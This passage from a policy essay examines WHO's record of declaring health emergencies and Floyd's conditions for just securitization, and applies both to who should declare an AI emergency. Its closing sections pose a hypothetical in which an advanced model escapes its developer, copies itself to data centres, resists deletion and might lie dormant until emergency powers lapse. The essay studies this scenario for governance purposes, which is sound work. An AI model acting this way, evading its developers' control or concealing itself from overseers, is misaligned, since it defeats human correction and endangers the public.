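The outbreak proved no more severe than seasonal flu, and governments were left with large amounts of unused vaccine. When WHO finally published the advisers' names in August 2010, many turned out to have close ties to drug companies that had profited. An inquiry by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, found grave shortcomings in how WHO had made its decisions. WHO's own review committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced those decisions. It thought the new definition matched what WHO had always intended, but it criticized the secrecy and the poor handling of conflicts of interest.

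### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen see a pattern in these events that they call the "emergency trap". An organization takes exceptional powers in a crisis, and its members make them permanent. When another possible threat appears, the legal authority, the committee and the plans are already in place, so a declaration takes less effort. Declaring is also more tempting, because it increases the organization's authority, and there is more pressure to do it, because people expect a body with emergency powers to use them.

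Powers left over from one emergency encourage the next securitizing move, so securitization can be a result of extraordinary powers as well as a cause of them.

Swine flu is weaker evidence for the trap than it appears. Chan's April declaration was reasonable given what she knew. The virus was new, dozens of people had died, and there was no reliable estimate of how dangerous it was. Her June announcement is harder to defend, because by then some health professionals were questioning the severity of the outbreak. But the vaccine contracts depended on the word "pandemic", which came from a separate warning scale that WHO had used since before the 2005 regulations. Chan could probably have activated the contracts without her new emergency power, although the secret committee that advised her existed because of that power.

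WHO has not declared emergencies very often either. It made nine declarations between April 2009 and May 2026, about one every two years. Its emergency committee met ten times over MERS, a deadly respiratory disease first identified in 2012, but WHO never declared it an emergency. The trap may be a real tendency that other pressures often outweigh.

Kreuder-Sonnen's later comparison of three organizations is more useful for judging whether civilians are safer. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalize support for terrorism, without a public debate. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts rather than making general laws for the world, but it legislated this way again in 2004 and 2014. During the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund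 gained the power to review and potentially veto Greek economic legislation in return for loans. WHO kept the powers it had taken during the SARS outbreak. Only one of these cases involves a security body, but all of them ended with lasting new powers. Kreuder-Sonnen chose cases in which organizations had taken emergency powers, so they can't show how often such powers last, but they do show that the powers can last even when military leaders aren't in charge.

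Armed forces can also become involved in a civilian field. In *The oversecuritization of global health*, Wenham (2019) argues that people now present too many health problems as security threats, including counterfeit medicines, salty foods and even Brexit, because the label brings political attention and money. She also sees a shift from describing health as a security issue to involving armed forces directly. For example, the United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to West Africa in 2014 to help fight Ebola. Wenham worries that people who see health workers as part of a military operation will stop accepting their help, even when extraordinary measures are necessary.

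### The opposite mistake

The Ebola epidemic that brought those troops is also the main case of WHO declaring too late. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An independent panel that WHO had commissioned called the delay unjustifiable. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. The criticism over swine flu may have made them more cautious too, though that is hard to prove.

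WHO depends on governments for money and for information about outbreaks, which gives it reasons to keep quiet as well as reasons to raise the alarm. Checks designed only to prevent false alarms could make its delays in declaring emergencies worse.

A second declaring body is one protection against a failure to declare. In August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency over mpox, a viral disease. WHO declared a global emergency the next day. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* describes Africa CDC's declaration as a significant moment in which an African institution asserted its own authority to declare an emergency. WHO had already announced a meeting of its emergency committee, so the case doesn't show that Africa CDC's declaration caused WHO's.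 But if WHO had hesitated as it did in 2014, Africa CDC's declaration would have made the delay much more obvious. A second body gives no similar protection against false alarms, since it may have the same incentives to declare.

WHO's members also changed the regulations after COVID-19. Since September 2025 the director-general has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert. To qualify, a communicable disease must be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action by whole governments and societies. This improves on 2009 because WHO can't change the definition by editing its website, but "high risk" still leaves much to the director-general's judgment. Eleven countries, including the United States,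 rejected the amendments, some only until their parliaments could vote.

### An early declaration in 2026

The amended rules got their first test when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and spread to Uganda. On 17 May 2026 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency before convening the committee. No director-general had done this before, according to *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an analysis on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Tedros found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

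Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congo and two in Uganda. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros gave his reasons for not waiting. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other. These facts pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this type of Ebola.

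He was right about the danger. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reports that there were 5,021 confirmed cases by mid-August, and that Tedros said the epidemic "had a big head start". On 17 November, WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Uganda did much better and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

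A prompt declaration could not replace the health workers who should have noticed the outbreak earlier. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States had cancelled about 80 percent of its aid agency's global health awards, which ended the work of thousands of people who watched for disease in their communities.

Some governments also disregarded WHO's advice to all other countries not to close borders or restrict travel. WHO had warned that people would then cross at places nobody monitors. Within days the United States barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. These governments might have acted without any declaration, but the episode shows that a declaring body can lose control of how others respond to its alarm.

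### Limiting the power to declare

The Copenhagen School's usual answer to such problems is desecuritization. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think this may fail, or may be the wrong goal when people need protection. They propose accepting that some issues will be treated as emergencies and limiting what the declaring body can do about them, as many national constitutions do.

Their main proposal is to separate two decisions that WHO's director-general makes alone: whether an emergency exists, and what to do about it. If a committee of member states made the first decision, the director-general could no longer gain authority by declaring an emergency. They also want rules, set in advance, that limit the available measures. WHO's regulations already partly do this by requiring respect for human rights and favouring the least intrusive measures that work.

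After the declaration, an assembly of member states can also review whether the emergency was justified, and lawyers or an independent panel can review whether the organization acted lawfully. Both reviews depend on transparency. Transparency also helps outsiders challenge a securitizing move early enough to make a difference, because they can see the evidence and the advisers' names. The critics of the swine flu decisions were mostly heard only after the crisis was over.

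WHO has become more open. It published the report of the committee's August 2026 meeting on Ebola, whereas in 2009 it would not name most of its advisers. But the director-general still makes both decisions, and in May 2026 he made the first one without the committee's advice. The regulations appear to allow this when the affected countries agree that there is an emergency.

Written limits also need somebody to enforce them. The regulations say that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's assembly after an emergency is declared. WHO declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, so on a plain reading its recommendations should have ended in 2015. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* reports that the director-general was still extending them after the committee's 45th meeting in May 2026. Polio is still a danger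 and the extensions may well be sensible, but a deadline that can go unenforced for eleven years would not restrain a less careful organization.

Separating the decisions delays the response, and the Ebola virus would have kept spreading while a committee of governments arranged a vote. One compromise is to let a single official raise the alarm and take modest measures immediately, but require another body's consent for anything severe. Tedros could still have acted as he did in May under this arrangement, because he could only issue advice.

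### Lessons for an AI regulator

Congress could let a civilian agency, such as the department Bernie Sanders wants to create, declare AI emergencies, but WHO's history suggests that civilian status would give only limited protection. The agency would have no troops and might be more open than an intelligence service. It could still fall into the emergency trap, because the trap comes from standing powers and weak checks, which civilian agencies can also have.

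The most important difference between WHO and a national AI regulator is that WHO can only make recommendations. Several member states didn't follow them in 2026. A national regulator could have the power to make a company shut down a model or stop training one, so a false alarm could do serious damage before anybody reviewed it. Separating the decision to declare an emergency from the decision about how to respond therefore matters more for an AI regulator than for WHO. Congress might let the agency declare an emergency and order companies to hand over information, for example, but require a court or a second body to approve a shutdown.

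A national regulator would also be easier to restrain than an international organization. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think international organizations are especially prone to the trap because they answer to no elected legislature and have few institutional checks. An American agency would face Congress, the courts and a national press. Kreuder-Sonnen warns, however, that judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, partly because it has information they lack. An appeals court recently showed such deference when it sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic. Judges would be a stronger check if the law guaranteed them access to the regulator's evidence, including classified evidence.

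Even a regulator with only advisory powers might cause serious consequences. Under the vaccine contracts, one word from WHO obliged governments to spend public money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited WHO's emergency declaration in their decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. An AI declaration could have similar effects if insurers excluded losses during a declared emergency, or if government contracts required agencies to stop using certain models. Legislators who create a power to declare should find out what other laws and contracts depend on it.

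Advisers' conflicts of interest would be a problem too. In 2009 many experts on flu vaccines had links to the companies that made them. Most people who understand the most advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them or taken their money. An adviser with shares in one laboratory might profit from an emergency order against another. The regulator could publish its advisers' names and financial interests before they give advice, which would cost almost nothing.

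Companies would also have a reason to hide accidents, just as governments hid outbreaks to protect trade. If reporting an escaped AI agent could lead to an emergency shutdown, some executives would hesitate to report it. WHO became much less dependent on governments once it could use information from doctors, journalists and others. An AI regulator would similarly need protected whistleblowers, outside testers and its own inspectors.

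Mistakes would be harder to recognize with AI than with disease. Everyone could eventually see that swine flu had been mild, because health agencies counted the deaths. If a regulator stopped a company from training a model and no disaster followed, people could disagree indefinitely about whether the order had prevented one. Reviewers would have to judge the decision by what the regulator knew when it acted. They would need a written record from the day of the declaration, stating the evidence, the expected harm and the findings that would have changed the regulator's decision.

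## When is emergency treatment justified, and how does it end?

If an AI system really could kill or disempower most of humanity, it may seem beside the point to study how officials come to describe AI as a threat. The danger would exist whatever they said, and people would need to know where it came from and how to escape it. Lewis-Jones similarly argues that nuclear war puts humanity in an emergency whether or not governments behave accordingly. The article cites a series of war games about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

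The Copenhagen School can reply that a real danger doesn't determine what to do about it. Two governments might correctly agree that advanced models can escape their developers' control, yet one might seize data centres by decree while the other passes a licensing law. That difference would affect a great many people. Wæver thinks that any securitization narrows the choices people consider and gives more power to a small elite. He therefore wants anyone who calls something a security issue to explain why and to say what will follow from doing so or not.

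In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, the security scholar Rita Floyd (2019) doubts that this will persuade many people. Most securitizing actors believe that the threat is real, and a theory that offers no way to determine when they are wrong gives them little reason to stop. An official who has just learned that a model is copying itself across the internet is unlikely to reconsider because a scholar points out that declaring an emergency is a political choice. Wæver's questions are still worth asking about the measures, but they don't help anyone decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify them.

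### Wæver's preference, and the case against it

Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, traces Wæver's general preference for desecuritization, the return of an issue to normal politics, to his work as a peace researcher in the 1980s. Wæver expected the Cold War to last and hoped that East and West could at least treat more of their dealings as ordinary economic, social or political matters. He also thought this would generally work better than securitizing problems.

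Wæver accepts, however, that responsible people must sometimes securitize an issue "in order to block the worst". Human extinction is surely a candidate, so someone could share his general preference against securitization and still support declaring an AI emergency. But Wæver offers no rule for recognizing such cases, because he regards each political situation as unique and wants people to take personal responsibility for their choices. Officials therefore have little guidance, and citizens have no agreed standard for judging what the officials did.

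Other writers worry more about threats that governments neglect because nobody has managed to securitize them. Sears's case for securing humanity rested on this worry. In *Symposium introduction*, a published exchange with four other scholars, Floyd thinks that lockdowns worked during the COVID-19 pandemic and that this weakened the view that desecuritization is morally better. One of the four, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, considers people who can't get the state to protect them. She argues that white supremacy threatens African Americans' basic needs through policing and health care, and that ordinary politics has failed to end it, so a movement such as Black Lives Matter might be justified in taking extraordinary measures itself.

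Neglect doesn't always justify emergency measures. Sometimes nobody has seriously tried ordinary law, which was largely Sanders's complaint in the Senate.

### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

*The Morality of Security* (Floyd, 2019) offers a set of conditions for judging whether a particular securitization is morally justified. The conditions take their structure from the just war tradition, a centuries-old debate about when a war may begin and how soldiers may fight it. Securitization need not involve killing, but like war it uses extraordinary measures that can do great harm and that leaders can misuse.

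She uses the word "securitization" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School. For her it includes the measures themselves, and only those that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. Biden's limits on investment in China are probably too mild to count. Before anyone takes such measures, five conditions must hold:

- A real existential threat exists. Floyd means a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species or individual people.
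- The referent object deserves protection. People do because they are valuable in themselves. A political order does only if it meets a minimum of its own people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect the referent object it has named.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm. Only protection from the threat counts as a good, so a government couldn't include a boost to its chip industry among the benefits of an AI emergency.
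- Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions apply while the emergency lasts. Officials should aim their measures only at the threat. They should choose effective measures that do the least harm, and these must harm the people they protect less than stopping the measures would. Officials should also respect a limited number of relevant human rights.

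Floyd argues that officials must end a justified emergency once they have neutralized the threat and any related new ones, and must end an unjustified one immediately. Ideally, they announce the end publicly and drop the emergency measures and language at once. They should then repair the damage in ways that suit the situation, so that the emergency doesn't return.

The just war tradition also requires a legitimate authority to make the decision. Floyd leaves out this requirement because groups other than states can securitize issues, and because she thinks the conditions on the referent object and on intention already exclude actors who securitize for their own benefit. Her theory therefore has no rule about whether a defence agency or a civilian regulator should declare an AI emergency, and the choice can matter only if it affects whether her other conditions are met.

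An actor that meets the five initial conditions may securitize an issue but doesn't have to. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of a later book, Floyd argues that securitizing becomes a duty once somebody has tried the less harmful options and they have failed. Until then officials are only predicting that an emergency would work best, and she thinks there is moral value in leaving them a choice. A failed attempt gives them much stronger evidence. Even an attempt that only partly works may reduce the danger, which is useful because a government has the money and staff for only so many emergencies. Floyd makes an exception when the evidence is already clear, so a government under attack from ballistic missiles doesn't have to try diplomacy first.

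### Who judges whether the threat is real?

*Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (Rataj 2022) points out that distinguishing just from unjust securitization requires determining which existential threats are real. Floyd judges this by the available evidence, so a leader's sincere belief isn't enough. But someone has to interpret the evidence, and experts on AI disagree widely about it.

Floyd's definition also doesn't specify what probability is sufficiently high, so officials could disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of extinction justifies an emergency. Sanders's argument from precaution satisfies Floyd's first condition only if the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. Lowering the required probability seems reasonable for extinction, but taken too far it would let officials justify almost anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

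With AI, the available evidence may also be limited to what the developer chooses to share, as California found after the July break-in at Hugging Face. A body that can't make a developer answer questions will have difficulty showing whether a threat is real.

The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in a crisis will stop to consider moral conditions, since declaring an emergency implies that there's no time to lose. Floyd replies that governments often have more time than this suggests. In Britain in 2020, the lockdown took legal effect a fortnight after Boris Johnson first told people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home. An escaped AI model might leave officials only hours, but they could still do much of the work beforehand by deciding what evidence they would need and finding out which data centres they could shut down without endangering hospital patients.

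Wolfendale objects that the success condition would condemn the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had almost no chance of success and which people now regard as heroic. Floyd replies that she compares the chance of success with that of the alternatives, so a desperate attempt can be justified if every less harmful option is even less likely to work. This matters for AI because an attempt to shut down a system much more capable than its makers might also have poor odds.

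Paul Roe, a security scholar, thinks Floyd's view of security is too narrow because many ways of making people safer do no harm that needs justifying. He imagines a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police could arrest the burglars, householders could install alarms, or the town could open youth centres that teach job skills. With AI, a government could delete a dangerous model, make power grids harder to attack, or change how companies build and test their systems. Floyd would probably agree that the milder options should come first when they work equally well, but Roe is right that her conditions deal much more with when to do harm than with how to avoid the need for it.

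The law professor Fiona de Londras makes the most troubling criticism for AI governance, which is that Floyd's conditions for exceptional measures don't apply to much of modern security policy. After September 2001, the UN Security Council and national governments built a lasting system of counterterrorism laws, databases and offices. Most of these measures were never meant to be temporary, so they hardly count as exceptional. Floyd concedes this, and thinks routine security measures need their own principles, with more emphasis on fair procedure and the audience's consent. Much of what the US government does about AI, including its investment limits and its unpublished testing framework, seems to be routine in this sense.

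### A hypothetical loss of control

In a hypothetical case, an American developer reports that it has lost control of an advanced model. The model has copied itself to rented servers in several commercial data centres, some of which also serve hospitals and banks. The developer has tried twice to delete the copies and failed. Earlier tests showed that the model could shut down a regional power grid for weeks, which in winter would kill many people.

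In one version of the case a defence agency declares an emergency, and in the other a civilian regulator does. Both have the developer's report and the same legal powers. Either can shut down the affected data centres for up to 30 days and search servers without the usual court orders.

| Floyd's condition | Defence agency declares | Civilian regulator declares |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | The developer's evidence supports it. A claim that a foreign state arranged the escape would need separate evidence. | The same evidence supports it. |
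| **Referent object worth protecting** | People who depend on the grid qualify. The country's military lead in AI does not. | The same people qualify. Public confidence in the AI industry does not. |
| **Right intention** | Doubtful if the agency keeps a copy of the model for its own use. | Doubtful if the regulator is covering up its failure to inspect the developer. |
| **More good than harm** | Probably met, unless rival states see military preparations in the shutdown and react dangerously. | Probably met, if hospitals get enough warning. |
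| **Better chance than milder options** | Likely if some copies are on hostile foreign networks. | Likely if the copies are on American servers and the companies will not cooperate voluntarily. |
| **Measures aimed only at the threat** | Not met if the agency also makes unrelated AI research secret. | Not met if the regulator also settles old disputes with the developer. |
| **Least harmful effective measures** | Not met if it shuts down whole data centres when isolating some servers would work. | The same test applies. |
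| **Respect for human rights** | Hard to check if the searches are secret. | Easier to check if the regulator publishes its orders. |

The facts about the model are the same in both versions, so who declares the emergency doesn't affect how real the threat is, though it can affect which threat the declaring body sees. A defence agency is more likely to suspect a foreign state, and might find real signs of foreign involvement that the regulator would miss. But if the agency declares an emergency over foreign sabotage when it has evidence only of an accident, it fails the first condition even though the model is dangerous.

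The body's choice of referent object also matters. A military lead in AI isn't a political order, a person or anything else on Floyd's list. The agency could argue that the lead protects the country's democratic order, which is on the list, but it would then have to show that the escaped model endangers that order.

Whether an emergency is justified can depend on which body declares it, most clearly because of the condition on success. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer and the cloud companies would have a 50 percent chance of removing every copy by cooperating voluntarily. If all the copies are on American servers, an order from either the regulator or an agency able to operate in foreign networks might raise the chance to 80 percent, and both would meet the condition. If some copies have reached servers in a hostile country, the regulator's order might leave the chance at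 50 percent, while the agency's might raise it to 70. Floyd would then permit the agency's emergency but not the regulator's, which would cause disruption without improving the odds.

This example shows that the response may need military skills, but that doesn't mean the military has to be in charge. The regulator could declare the emergency and ask the defence agency to deal with the foreign copies. If that worked equally well and did less harm, for instance by alarming other governments less, the agency would struggle to show that its own declaration was necessary.

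Intention is harder to judge because outsiders can't observe officials' motives and would have to infer them from what the body did with the copies it found. The Pentagon has already shown, in its dispute with Anthropic, how much it wants advanced models without the developer's restrictions, so people would have reason to ask whether it had deleted this one. A regulator would face a different suspicion if it had approved the developer's safeguards a month earlier. In either case, an independent witness to the deletion would be better evidence than a statement of good intentions.

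It is less clear whether either body would have a duty to act. The developer has tried to delete the copies alone, but nobody has yet tried voluntary cooperation with the cloud companies. Floyd's general rule would require one attempt at cooperation before emergency action became a duty. But if the model is making new copies every hour, even one attempt might let it spread too far to contain, and the case would resemble the missile attack.

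The case also fits awkwardly into Floyd's classification of threats. She distinguishes threats that people intend, threats they cause unintentionally, and threats no human causes. The developer seems to have caused this one unintentionally, perhaps by neglecting a foreseeable danger. Floyd observes that when people cause a threat by neglect, there is usually still somebody to persuade, so milder options remain. But persuading the developer to be more careful after the escape wouldn't stop the copies already running.

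### Four ways out of an emergency

Floyd says when an emergency ought to end. Hansen found that scholars had used the idea of desecuritization to describe four different processes.

In change through stabilization, the underlying conflict continues but the parties handle more of it through ordinary politics. Her example is Cold War détente, which required each bloc to accept the other's existence. Stabilization can help keep bad governments in power, however, and either side can return to emergency treatment later.

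Replacement means that one issue leaves the security agenda while another takes its place. Turkey, for example, stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security problems and began treating northern Iraq as one. Some theorists think every political community needs an enemy, which would make replacement unavoidable, but Hansen doesn't accept that it is always unavoidable.

In rearticulation, people find a political solution to the original dispute. Denmark and its German neighbours fought over their border in 1848–50 and again in 1864. A referendum in 1920 and later policies on minorities turned the border into an ordinary political question, and today it is hardly a political question.

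Hansen calls the remaining form silencing, in which an issue disappears from discussion and the people affected lose out. The political scientist Megan MacKenzie studied Sierra Leone after its civil war. International organizations and their local partners saw male former fighters as a possible danger to the peace and funded programmes to help them return to civilian life. They described women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed much of the funding and attention.

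Floyd wants a public declaration that an emergency is over. Hansen, following Wæver, argues that nobody can desecuritize an issue just by declaring that it is no longer a threat, because the statement keeps people thinking in terms of threats. Both can be right about an AI emergency. A formal declaration can end legal powers on the day an official signs it, but people may go on treating AI as an enemy, or may have stopped worrying weeks earlier.

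### Ending the hypothetical emergency

With an expiry date, the powers to shut down data centres and search servers would lapse after 30 days unless renewed. This would shift the burden of justification from critics who want to end the powers to officials who want to keep them. The record of such dates isn't encouraging. De Londras observes that the UN's counterterrorism bodies have time-limited mandates that are always renewed, and presidents have renewed the AI investment emergency every year. The date would be a stronger check if a separate body, such as Congress, had to approve any extension.

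No one can choose in advance an end date that matches the danger. If searchers delete the last copy on day four, Floyd's timing rule requires the emergency to end then, and hospitals shouldn't have to wait another 26 days for their data. If copies are still running on day 30, the powers might lapse too soon. A model capable of planning might stay inactive until they lapsed. The order would also need a condition for ending early, such as ten days in which nobody finds a running copy, and a quick way to restore the powers if one turns up.

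Published findings would let outsiders check whether the declaring body had met that condition. It could report each week how many copies it had found, what they had been doing and what had happened to them. Hansen warns that securitization can hide the information that would lead people to demand its end. A defence agency would probably classify more of the details than a regulator would, so an inspector with a security clearance might have to confirm the main facts. A regulator would face pressure to protect the developer's trade secrets. Either body would have good reason to withhold the exact method of escape until other developers had fixed the same weakness.

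If the powers lapsed and nobody published anything, the emergency would end by silencing. Patients harmed by the shutdown would get no explanation, and other developers would learn little from the accident. Silence can also cause trouble later. Hansen suggests that the suppression of discussion about wartime massacres in Yugoslavia gave politicians material for reviving old fears in the late 1980s. People who never learned what the escaped model had done might believe almost anything about it during the next scare.

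A handover to ordinary regulation would address the conditions that allowed the escape. The regulator could require secure test environments, inspections and prompt reports of lost control. Companies could object to the rules at hearings and appeal decisions. If these rules worked, the emergency would end by rearticulation, because the government would have dealt with the cause as well as the copies. Floyd's call for repair might mean compensating the hospitals and businesses that lost their servers through no fault of their own.

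The handover could also go wrong in different ways depending on which body declared the emergency. A defence agency would have to hand its authority to another institution, so people could see whether it had. But it might instead replace the emergency with a new one, by announcing that the escaped model was gone and that a rival state had probably obtained a copy. A civilian regulator would be handing over to itself, so the same staff could keep searching servers without court orders and call it routine supervision. Few outsiders would notice this form of the emergency trap. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the law so that the emergency powers ended completely and the regulator had to propose any permanent rules from scratch, justifying each one and taking public comment.
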